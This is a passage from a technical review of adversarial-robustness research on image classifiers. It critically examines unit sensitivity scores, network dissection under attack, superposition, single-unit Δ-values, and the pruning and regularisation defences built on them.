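|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The average similarity over the 90 ordered pairs of classes fell from about 0.28 at the peak to 0.10 at the end. Wei and colleagues explain the fall in terms of features that classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels distinguish these two classes from the other eight but not from each other. They also raise the truck score of an automobile, which increases the training loss, so late in training the network comes to depend on features that only one class has.

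This complicates the alignment idea because a network may lose robustness by concentrating on each class's most distinctive channels. A second complication is that Yan and colleagues drew their profiles from a network that had already overfitted. Its robust accuracy had fallen from a peak of 50.6% to 46.6% by the end of training, and the cat profile might have looked different at the peak.

Still, shared features do not explain robustness by themselves. The network at epoch 10 had almost twice the similarity of the final network but was less robust. Wei and colleagues also did not check whether the classes that share the most features are the most robust, so their results do not explain the difference between automobiles and cats.

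### Testing whether the suppressed channels are the harmful ones

Yan and colleagues doubt that Bai and colleagues' method suppresses the channels that an attack over-activates. The method multiplies each channel by an added classifier's weight for one class. This is the true class during training and the class that the added classifier predicts at test time.

The original frequency plots address part of the criticism. Bai and colleagues wanted to suppress the channels that natural images rarely activate, and in networks trained this way, those channels are less active under attack.

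But the plots do not establish that those channels were harmful, because a rarely active channel can have a positive or negative weight. Bai and colleagues could have settled this by multiplying each channel's shift by its final-layer weight. They could also have tested whether the choice of channels mattered by shuffling the multipliers among the channels, much as Zhang and colleagues stabilised random units.

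The multipliers can be negative, which reverses the sign of a channel's activation and may increase its magnitude. If an attack makes the added classifier predict "ship" for an airplane, the method will favour channels associated with ships. This may be why the gain disappeared when Yan and colleagues attacked the added classifier directly.

To test their hypothesis, Yan and colleagues multiplied each channel by a non-negative factor that grows with the channel's estimated relevance to the two highest-scoring classes. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, this scaling raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 44.72% to 48.70%.

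Most of that gain seems to come from avoiding robust overfitting. At each network's most robust epoch, accuracy was 49.47% without the mask and 49.76% with it, a difference well within sampling error. In a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the mask lowered the best accuracy from 54.17% to 52.03%. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for natural and adversarial images, the mask lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.83% to 43.65%.

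The mask doesn't reliably pick out the harmful channels either, because the true class is unknown at test time. Using the top two classes makes it more likely to include the true one. In the network without the mask, the true class was among the top two for 71.7% of images attacked with PGD-20, and was the top class for 46.6%. But adding a channel's relevances to the two classes can hide the fact that it supports one and opposes the other. If an attacked image of an automobile has "truck" and "automobile" as its top classes, a channel with a relevance of 1 to "truck" and −0.5 to "automobile" gets a total of 0.5, so the mask favours it even though it helps the attack.

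Results for single classes are the most direct check on the idea that poor alignment makes a class fragile. If the idea is right, a mask that improves alignment everywhere should help the fragile classes most. Under PGD-20, the mask raised robust accuracy from 16.7% to 22.3% for cats and from 25.5% to 28.8% for deer, an average gain of about 4.5 percentage points. Yan and colleagues conclude that the mask reduces the imbalance between classes. But overall accuracy rose from 46.64% to 51.23%, and since every class has the same number of test images, the other eight classes must have gained about 4.6 points on average, slightly more than cats and deer.

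## What the most sensitive units respond to

The scores described so far measure how much a unit's activation changes under attack, but not what the unit responds to. If the most sensitive units detected wheels or faces, one could describe an error in ordinary words, such as "the attack hid the wheels." Several studies have looked for such descriptions, first for single units and more recently for directions that combine many units.

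### Network dissection under attack

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, examined a ResNet-152 with network dissection, a method from 2017 that matches units to concepts. It needs pictures in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. The Broden dataset has such marks for colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. For each unit, the method has four steps:

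1. Run the network on all the pictures and enlarge the unit's map of responses to the size of the picture.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 5% of the unit's responses exceed, over the whole dataset.
3. Mark the pixels above the threshold. They form the unit's mask for that picture.
4. Compare the masks with the marked pixels of each concept.

The comparison divides the pixels that the two have in common by the pixels that belong to either:

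IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where Mₖ(x) is the mask of unit k on picture x and L_c(x) is the area marked with concept c. If a unit's masks cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 60 and the overlap is 40, the score is 40/120, or 0.33. Xu and colleagues call a unit a concept detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. In this example an overlap of seven pixels would be enough, so a "lamp detector" may respond mostly to other things.

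They then attacked the pictures with untargeted PGD and measured each unit's sensitivity by how much its mask changed:

vₖ = average over pairs of ‖Mₖ(x) − Mₖ(x′)‖₂

Since a mask contains only zeros and ones, the norm is the square root of the number of pixels that enter or leave it. If 60 pixels leave and 40 enter, the pair contributes 10. Using masks stops layers with large responses from looking more sensitive, but it hides any change that does not cross the threshold, such as a pixel going from twice the threshold to ten times the threshold.

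Xu and colleagues tested whether sensitive units are also interpretable by comparing the overlap scores of the most sensitive units with those of randomly chosen units. They made 24 comparisons, using six group sizes from 10 to 100 units in each of four layers. The sensitive units scored significantly higher (p < 0.05) in most comparisons, while about one such result would be expected by chance. The link was stronger in the two deeper layers. Among the 100 most sensitive units, detectors of colours and textures were the most common in the shallower layers, and detectors of objects and parts became more common in the deeper ones.

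The link is probably real, but a p-value does not measure its strength, and even a small difference becomes more significant as the groups grow. The comparison between layers is also uneven, because 100 units make up 39% of the shallowest layer tested (256 units) but only 5% of the deepest (2,048 units). The deep group is therefore a far more extreme selection.

The test also defines interpretability loosely, as the average of a unit's overlap scores over all concepts. With four concepts, a unit that scores 0.12 on lamps and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.03 on each, though only the first is a concept detector. The square root in the sensitivity score may also favour unselective units. A unit whose mask changes by 100 pixels on each of 100 pictures scores 10, whereas one whose mask changes by 10,000 pixels on a single picture scores 1. Units that are active in many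 pictures could therefore score high on both measures without detecting any particular concept.

Individual attacks are easier to interpret. When Xu and colleagues perturbed an image of a table lamp so that the classifier labeled it a studio couch, units for "lamp" in the last layer responded less and units for "sofa" responded more. An attack that changed an airliner's label to "seashore" suppressed "airplane" units and promoted "beach" units, but a unit for "blue" in an early layer responded to both the original and perturbed images, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue. The stronger "sofa" response is expected in a targeted attack, but the examples do show that some of the units involved correspond to recognizable concepts.

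A preliminary defence switched off sensitive units whose concept matched the attack's target. This improved robustness and slightly reduced natural accuracy, but a defender would not normally know the target.

### Pictures of the top three units

Zhang and colleagues used similar masks to show what sensitive units respond to. In one layer each of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, they picked the three units with the highest neuron sensitivity and the three with the lowest. For each unit, they displayed the five natural images that activated it most, next to the attacked versions. Under attack, the sensitive units' masks moved from small, specific regions to noisy backgrounds, while the insensitive units' masks hardly changed.

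Much of this contrast follows from the selection, because a unit at the top of the ranking must have a map that changes. The choice of images adds to the effect, because a unit that is already responding near its natural maximum has more room to fall than to rise. The real finding is that the masks moved to the background, since the ranking did not determine where they would go.

Three units are too few to show how common that move is. Even in a random sample of the sensitive units, it would be unsurprising for all three to make it if the true share were 40%, since the probability is about 0.06 (0.4³). These three were not chosen at random, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as the most typical. Counting the units that make the move across the whole top 10%, and reporting the share of each mask that falls on the background before and after the attack, would settle the question.

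The insensitive units may also be less interesting than they seem, because a unit that barely responds to an image has little activation for an attack to reduce. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* found that 95 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 captured nothing in a picture of a plane.

That study ranks units for a single image in two ways. The first replaces one small square of the natural image with the same square of the attacked image, records how much the true class's probability falls, and repeats this across the picture. Units whose masks overlap most with the damaging squares rank highest. The second multiplies each unit's pooled activation by its final-layer weight and measures the gap between the range of typical values for natural images of the true class and the range for the wrong class.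 If the ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.2, the gap is 0.2, and if they overlap, it is zero.

The two rankings can differ completely. In one image of a cat that the attack made the classifier label a dog, unit 403 ranked high by the first method, but its activation times weight hardly changed. Its mask had moved from the cat's face to its feet. In dogs misclassified as cats, the mask moved the other way. The study treats this movement as part of the explanation for the error, but pooling reduces each channel to its mean, so the movement cannot change any class score unless the mean also changes. The mean could have changed if the products use the cat weight before the attack and the dog weight after it. Unit 403 is better evidence of a change in earlier layers than of a cause of the error.

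The second ranking includes a clearer case. Unit 476 responded to the wheels and tail of a plane, and unit 214 to the wheels of cars. When the attack turned the plane into a car, unit 476 stopped responding and unit 214 responded to the plane's wheels. When cars became planes, unit 214 stopped responding and unit 476 responded to the cars' wheels. An attack aimed at "car" must activate units that support "car", but those units need not respond at the wheels. Their response there suggests that the network still located the wheels but assigned them to the wrong vehicle.

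### Units that fire without their object

A unit usually gets a name such as "wheel unit" from the natural images that activate it most. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) checked whether such names still fit when the images are adversarial. They attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together to make ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one targeting each of the ten least likely classes. For each unit, they looked at the 1% of natural images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

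On natural images, unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 seemed to detect bird heads. The adversarial images that activated it most showed many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, and it did not fire for adversarial images of real birds. The units that seemed to detect the most specific objects had activations that matched the actual content of the adversarial images least and the attack's target classes most.

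Dong and colleagues conclude that such units detect patches that help the network tell classes apart, rather than objects themselves. This is compatible with the useful, non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, since a unit can predict birds well on natural images and still respond to a pattern that no person would call a bird. A name based on a unit's response to natural images is therefore unsafe as an explanation of an attack. If the "bird-head unit" becomes more active, the network has not necessarily found something like a bird's head.

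Another measure is the distance between an adversarial image's features and those of natural images of its original class, divided by the usual distance within that class. A value of 1 means the image is as close as a typical member. The average in VGG-16 was 1.26 and dropped to 0.99 after adversarial training with an added penalty on changes in the last convolutional layer. However, the adversarially trained network was tested on images made to fool the original networks. It classified 45.7% of these correctly, against 0.3% for the original VGG-16, so part of the improvement comes from facing an attack aimed at other networks.

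Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper with the same title, avoided this problem by attacking each network separately. They used network dissection on both natural and attacked Broden images and counted the units that matched a concept.

| Network | Objects, natural | Objects, attacked | Textures, natural | Textures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
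| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 30.9% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 33.8% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

In the standard networks, more than four fifths of the object units lost their match under attack. Adversarial training preserved most of the texture units in both architectures, but object units only in VGG-16. In ResNet-18, object units lost their match almost as often as they did without adversarial training.

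One likely reason is that these networks were not very robust. Dong and colleagues trained them on the one-step attack but tested the units with a many-step attack. Mądry and colleagues had found that one-step training gives no protection against PGD at larger budgets. Even a one-step attack with a budget of 1/255 cut the adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 54.0% to 27.6%. The table is therefore weak evidence of how object units behave in a network trained on PGD.

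### Directions instead of units

All these studies assume that individual units are the right things to label. A network may instead store a feature as a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many units. If few features are present at once, the network can represent more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

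The overlap has a price. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

A unit's reading of its target feature includes interference, the sum of contributions from other features that overlap with it. This interference stays small on a natural image because most features are absent, but an attacker can raise many of them together. If 50 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 adds 1.0 to the reading, even though each contributes only 0.02.

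Scoring units one by one can also understate changes along a direction that combines many units. Suppose a feature is the sum of 100 units, each with a weight of 0.1. An attack that raises every unit by 0.1 raises the feature by 1.0. If only one of these units shifted, by 0.5, it would rank above every unit in the first attack by activation shift, but the feature would rise by only 0.05.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks become more vulnerable as they pack in more features per dimension, but left it uncertain how far this explains adversarial images in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units. Attacks on the standard networks activated many interfering features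 at once, while attacks on the adversarially trained ones activated only a few features, much as natural inputs do.

The true features of a real classifier are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several stages of a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation pattern from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis counted the active directions for each image.

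| Stage | Natural | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Residual stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Residual stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Residual stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Residual stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD increased the number of active autoencoder directions by 12% at the first convolution and made it 2.8 times as large in the last stage. Shifts in single units also grow in late layers. Gorton and Lewis see the increase as a sign that attacks exploit interference, but there are other possible causes. An autoencoder trained on natural images may need many directions to approximate an unfamiliar pattern, whatever produced it. Bai and colleagues found that PGD tends to enlarge responses in standard networks, and larger responses push more directions past their activation threshold.

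The count doesn't measure shift either, because it stays the same if an attack switches off 100 directions and switches on 100 others. The one-step attack may have done something like this in the last stage, where the average rose by only two.

Gorton and Lewis compared standard and adversarially trained networks using the autoencoders' reconstruction error. At the same number of active directions, the error was lower for more robust networks, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other change that would lower it, but robust networks may also keep less information. If a layer's responses varied along only eight perpendicular directions, an autoencoder with eight active directions could rebuild them perfectly, whether or not other layers had superposition. Neither these errors nor the counts, which compare natural with attacked images, measure how far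 the learned directions shift in both kinds of network.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They computed each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

F is an effective count of directions, so four directions with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. Adversarial training increased both F and robustness on simple tasks when the network had plenty of capacity, but F fell on complex tasks or in small networks. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet plausibly belongs to the second group, so the result of Gorton and Lewis may hold there without holding in general.

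Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by using the final-layer weights, where each class has a known direction. For an attack from truck to car, they predicted the effect on every other class from the overlap between that class's weights and the difference between the car and truck weights. They compared these predictions with the direction in which the perturbation actually pushed each class. In vision transformers that compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two units, the correlation was 0.89. With ten units, it was 0.16. In ResNet-50, the correlation likewise fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

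Interference predicts the pattern of an attack when the layer has few units, but it does not explain how vulnerable these transformers are. As the layer widened from two units to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They leave the effect of adversarial training on these directions to future work.

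To test whether autoencoder directions preserve an attack's effect, they also replaced one layer's activations in a CLIP-family transformer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The network still misclassified 98% to 99% of attacked images when the replaced layer was 2, 5 or 8, and 89% when it was layer 11. The learned directions therefore preserve most of the attack's effect, which is a reason to measure shifts along them.

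Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, found directions by a simpler method. They factorised the activations of five standard ImageNet networks into a few patterns across channels, using 42,000 images attacked with three gradient methods. They then decomposed the changes caused by the attacks and found that a subset of the components was responsible for the attacks' success. These components were similar for attacks with the same target class, regardless of the image's original class or the attack method. Zhang and colleagues saw the same dependence on the target in their lists of sensitive units in late layers. Averaging over untargeted attacks would therefore mix different directions as well as different rankings of units.

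## How little a single unit must change to alter the prediction

The sensitivity ratio, channel magnitudes and similar scores measure how an attacked image affects the units. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) instead kept the image fixed, changed one unit's output directly, and calculated how large the change had to be before the classifier gave a different answer. They call this quantity "neuron sensitivity", but Zhang and colleagues use the same name for another score, so this report uses "Δ-value", after Suri and Evans's symbol.

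### The Δ-value and its closed form

Suppose a network assigns image x to class y. The Δ-value of unit m is the smallest change to that unit's output that changes the predicted class while all other units in the layer keep their values. A unit with a low Δ-value is sensitive. In most layers, finding the Δ-value would require a search because the later layers respond nonlinearly, but at the penultimate layer simple algebra gives it directly.

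Adding δ to unit m raises the score of class y by wᵧₘ · δ and the score of a rival class k by wₖₘ · δ. The rival draws level when zₖ + wₖₘ · δ = zᵧ + wᵧₘ · δ, which gives

δ = (zᵧ − zₖ) / (wₖₘ − wᵧₘ)

The Δ-value is the smallest absolute value of δ over all the rival classes. Suppose an image scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "truck", and a unit has weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.7 for the three classes. "Dog" catches up with "cat" when the unit rises by 2/0.4 = 5, and "truck" does when it rises by 3/1.5 = 2. The Δ-value is therefore 2, set by "truck" even though "dog" has the second-highest score. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves a similar result for attacks on a linear classifier's whole input, where the easiest target is the class with the smallest score gap divided by the length of the weight difference.

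A negative δ means the unit's activation must decrease, but the activation of a unit that follows a ReLU cannot go below zero. If a unit has an activation of 1 and would have to drop by 2, no possible change to it will alter the prediction. The code that Suri (2020) released assumes non-negative activations and allows infinite Δ-values, presumably for such cases.

The formula uses only the class scores of the natural image and the final-layer weights, so it needs no attack, norm or perturbation budget. It doesn't include the unit's own activation, so a unit whose activation no image can change may still have a low Δ-value. For a given image and rival class, the score gap is the same for every unit, so the ranking of the units depends only on their weight differences.

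Evans and Tanner (a different Evans) answer the same question for weights in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), which derives the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen change in the output. For a single image and the final layer, their result implies that the smallest change that closes a score gap γ has length γ / (√2 · ‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of the activation vector. The activations play the role that weight differences play in the Δ-value. For earlier layers, the exact formula requires the rest of the network to be locally invertible. ReLUs generally break this condition, and the method then gives only an upper bound. Suri and Evans worked only at the penultimate layer and left the others to future work.

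### Attacks aimed at one unit

A low Δ-value matters only if some image within the budget can push the unit that far. To test this, Suri and Evans picked the unit with the lowest scaled Δ-value for each image and searched for a perturbation that would move it by that amount. They repeated the attack on the next units in the ranking, up to 16, and counted a success if any attempt worked. They attacked VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with budgets of 3 and 4/255. For comparison, they ran PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The table gives success rates in percent.

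| Network and training | Natural accuracy | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, 1 unit | ℓ2, 16 units | ℓ∞, PGD | ℓ∞, 1 unit | ℓ∞, 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0 | 97.8 | 33.0 | 97.7 | 100 | 34.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial | 86.7 | 36.4 | 9.4 | 31.8 | 71.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 78.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 100 |
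| ImageNet, ℓ2 adversarial | 57.9 | 64.9 | 30.4 | 47.3 | 70.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ adversarial | 62.4 | 86.7 | 53.3 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

Changing one unit is enough to alter the prediction for about a third of CIFAR-10 images in the standard network and for nearly all ImageNet images. The difference between the datasets may come from the number of classes, since an ImageNet image has 999 other classes and one of them is likely to be close to the predicted one. With 16 attempts, the attack matches PGD on the standard networks and comes within 4 to 8 points of it on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, it falls 12 to 18 points short of PGD.

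On the standard CIFAR-10 network, one attempt succeeds on 34.1% of images. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on 81% of images after four attempts and 96% after eight. The measured rates are 74.9% and 96.6%, so changing some single unit alters the prediction for most images. On the ℓ∞-trained network, one attempt succeeds on 15.7% of images, and the same calculation predicts 75% after eight attempts and 93% after 16. The measured rates are only 41.2% and 47.9%, because the attempts mostly succeed on the same images. All 16 fail on about half the images.

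Some of the shortfall on ImageNet could come from how successes are counted. Suri and Evans define success as one minus accuracy, which includes images the network misclassifies without any attack. The single-unit figures cannot follow this definition, because the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 21.7% of natural images and the one-unit attack succeeds on only 15.7%. Suri's code counts changed predictions instead. If the PGD figures do follow the definition, they include the roughly 40% of natural images that the adversarially trained ImageNet networks misclassify. One set of ImageNet figures is also inconsistent. For the ℓ2-trained network, success under the ℓ2 attack falls from 48.1% with four units to 46.0% with eight, which could not happen in a single run.

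The name "single-unit attack" also overstates how well the attack isolates one unit. The code searches for an image whose penultimate-layer activations are close to those of the natural image except at the chosen unit, which gets extra weight. From the images generated during the search, it keeps the one with the highest classifier loss. The chosen unit need not reach its target, and the other units can change too.

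The success rates by rank suggest that changes in units other than the target also matter. In both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the success rate falls as the Δ-value rises over the first 400 or so of the 512 units, as one would expect if the Δ-value measured a real weakness. The pattern disappears for the remaining units. These units hardly vary over the whole dataset, so an image is unlikely to push them as far as their Δ-values require, yet attacks aimed at them still change predictions. A useful control would be to reset every unit except the target to its natural value and count how many attacks still succeed.

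*NAT* (2025) also targets single neurons, but does so to produce perturbations that fool other networks too. It trains a generator to disrupt one neuron of a network's embedding at a time, because attacks on the whole embedding tend to disturb a few neurons with similar meanings.

### Why the Δ-values barely differ after adversarial training

Suri and Evans plotted the Δ-values of a standard and an adversarially trained VGG-19 and found similar distributions, with most values moderate or low. Zhang and colleagues, among others, measured large differences in activation shift between such networks. These results are compatible because the Δ-value depends on the final layer's weights and the gap between class scores, whereas the activation shift depends on everything between the image and the unit.

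Suppose a unit has a Δ-value of 1 in both networks. If an attack can change the unit by up to 1.5 in the standard network but only 0.4 in the adversarially trained one, it can reach that threshold only in the standard network. The success rates are consistent with this explanation, since an attack on one unit works about twice as often on the standard CIFAR-10 network as on the ℓ∞-trained one. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) measures the largest change an attack can cause in one unit, which Δ-values do not capture.

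How far a perturbation can push a unit depends partly on the unit's incoming weights. If each input changes by ε, a unit with 100 incoming weights of 0.1 can change by at most 10ε, and a unit with 100 incoming weights of 1 can change by at most 100ε. The two units could still have identical outgoing weights, and so identical Δ-values. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reports that concentrating most of a layer's weight in a few units creates a small number of highly sensitive directions, which attacks exploit even after adversarial training.

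Retraining experiments give more direct evidence that the robustness lies before the final layer. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) reset the last layers of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and retrained only those layers on natural images. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose slightly when they retrained just the end of the network, and dropped suddenly once they included more of the earlier blocks. They also trained a new CIFAR-10 final layer on features from CIFAR-100 networks, again using only natural images. Robust accuracy was 17.7% with adversarially trained features and zero with standard ones.

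Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) report in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* that retraining only the high-level layers is not enough to make a network robust, and they trace the weakness to low-level feature extraction. A sensitivity score computed only on the final layer would therefore miss this weakness.

The final layer still matters, though. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, repeated the retraining for several budgets. For a ResNet-18 trained and tested at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the budget Suri and Evans used on CIFAR-10, retraining the final layer lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points. At a budget of 3, robust accuracy fell from 22.85% to 8.71%, while natural accuracy rose from 59.25% to 67.69%. Evidently, some of the features were predictive but less robust, and the original final layer had used them less than the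 new one did.

The similarity of the Δ-values also depends on how they are scaled. Multiplying a unit's responses by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes its Δ-value ten times as large. Dividing the Δ-value by the standard deviation of the unit's natural responses would correct for this. The released code first subtracts the unit's mean response, which makes little sense because the Δ-value is already a change. For example, one unit might have a mean of 2 and a Δ-value of 3, and another a mean of 0 and a Δ-value of 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first must move by six standard deviations and the second by four, but the code scores them 2 and 4 and ranks the first as more sensitive. Because the published plot shows these scaled values, its two curves could look alike even if the Δ-values divided by the standard deviation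 alone differed.

### Removing the sensitive units

Suri and Evans began with the hope that pruning sensitive units would make a network more robust. They ranked the penultimate units by average Δ-value and set the final-layer weights of some of them to zero. Removing the most sensitive 20%, about 100 units, lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the units from the insensitive end made almost no difference. No amount of pruning improved robustness while preserving accuracy, in either standard or adversarially trained networks. (The released pruning script stops with an error whichever units one selects, so these results must come from another version.)

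The closed form explains most of this. A unit with weights of 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog" has a low Δ-value because the difference of 4 is in the denominator. The same difference means that an activation of 1 puts "cat" 4 points further ahead of "dog", and pruning the unit removes those 4 points. A unit with nearly equal weights for all classes has a high Δ-value and contributes almost nothing. Many of the insensitive units also hardly respond to anything, so removing them has little effect whatever their weights. At the penultimate layer, "sensitive" therefore means nearly the same as "influential". Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they scaled down the units with the largest shifts.

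Suri and Evans overstate the result when they say it contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' view that features divide into robust and merely useful ones. A low Δ-value does not mean that an attacker can reverse the unit's relationship with the label, so pruning by Δ-value may well have removed robust features.

The 3-point loss is also hard to interpret, because when a network misclassifies more natural images, fewer correct classifications remain for an attack to overturn. The figures probably come from an adversarially trained network, since the standard one had almost no robustness to lose. If it was the ℓ∞-trained network under the ℓ∞ attack, natural accuracy fell from 78.3% to 69.3% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 43.6%. The share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack would have risen from 60% to 63%.

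Sensitive units can be removable faults when an attacker has planted them. A backdoored network behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, and then outputs the attacker's chosen class. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturbed each unit's weights and biases to raise the loss, then pruned the units most sensitive to the perturbation. In ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, pruning reduced the trigger's success rate by an average of 96.4 percentage points and accuracy on clean images by only 1.5. Wu and Wang explain that the network can do without backdoor units because they are dormant on clean images. Units with low Δ-values, by contrast, are active on ordinary images.

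Pruning can also help against adversarial images if the rest of the network adapts to it. Madaan and colleagues improved robustness by learning which units to drop while they trained the network adversarially. When they pruned first, fixed the selection and then trained adversarially, robustness improved only marginally and accuracy on unperturbed images fell.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modified networks that had already been adversarially trained. Without removing any units, it replaced each response close to its channel's mean with the mean itself, on the theory that small variations there carry little information. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack. But the replacement has zero gradient wherever it applies, which can make gradient-based attacks less effective, and the tailored attack that Bunzel cites eliminated the gain on the best CIFAR-10 network.

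### Training for high Δ-values

If one cannot remove the sensitive units, one might train a network to have none. Maximising the Δ-values directly led to degenerate solutions, in which the network inflated its class scores or shrank its weights. Suri and Evans therefore penalised two related quantities:

R = λ₁ · top |wᵧₘ − wₖₘ| + λ₂ · top ( aₘ · |wᵧₘ − wₖₘ| / Σⱼ aⱼ )

where "top" is the average over the units with the largest values, 16 by default in the code. The first term discourages large weight differences between classes, and the second discourages any unit from supplying too much of the lead of one class over another. Training used natural images only and took little longer than standard training.

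With the penalty, nearly all units had high Δ-values, and natural accuracy was 92.9%, almost the same as without it. In the ℓ∞ test, PGD succeeded on 49.9% of images, compared with 53.4% for the ℓ∞-trained network, which had lost almost 15 points of natural accuracy.

The attack on 16 units succeeded on 66.9% of images. In the adversarially trained networks this attack is always weaker than PGD, so its higher success rate here suggests that PGD missed some adversarial images. Differences in how successes were counted cannot explain the gap. The network misclassifies 7.1% of natural images, so even if all of those changed class under attack, at least 59.8% of images went from right to wrong. Only 92.9% were right before the attack, so robust accuracy is at most 92.9 − 59.8 = 33.1%, not the 50.1% implied by the PGD result. The 16-unit attack also succeeded more often than PGD in the ℓ2 test,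 by 45.5% to 41.1%, but differences in counting could explain that gap.

Another warning sign in Suri and Evans's results is that adversarial images made for a standard network often fooled the regularised one too. They suspect that the two networks have similar decision boundaries, but the images would also be expected to transfer if the regularised network's gradients were misleading PGD. The penalty may have made the loss harder for PGD to increase without removing the adversarial images. The true robust accuracy could be well below 33.1%, since an image counts as robust only if it withstands PGD, the unit attacks and the transferred images.

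High Δ-values would not guarantee robustness even with perfect attacks, because each Δ-value measures a change in one unit while all the others stay fixed. Suppose the gap between two classes is 5 and each of 512 units has a weight difference of 0.1. Every unit then has a Δ-value of 50, which looks very safe, but an attack that shifts each unit by just 0.1 in the harmful direction changes the gap by 512 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5.12 and flips the prediction. If one unit instead has a weight difference of 2.26 and the rest have none, that unit's Δ-value is only 2.2. The shortest joint movement that changes the prediction has an ℓ2 length of 2.2 in both cases. Spreading out the weights, as the penalty encourages, can therefore multiply the lowest Δ-value by more than twenty without moving the decision boundary any further away.

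## The largest shift an attack can cause in one unit, in networks and in monkey cortex

A Δ-value gives the change a unit needs before the prediction flips. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, instead measured the change an attacker can produce in a unit. (This Guo is not the one behind the evaluation framework.) They compared network units with neurons in a macaque monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Neurons there respond to complex features and together carry information about an object's category, so the area corresponds loosely to a network's penultimate layer.

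### Why each unit gets its own attack

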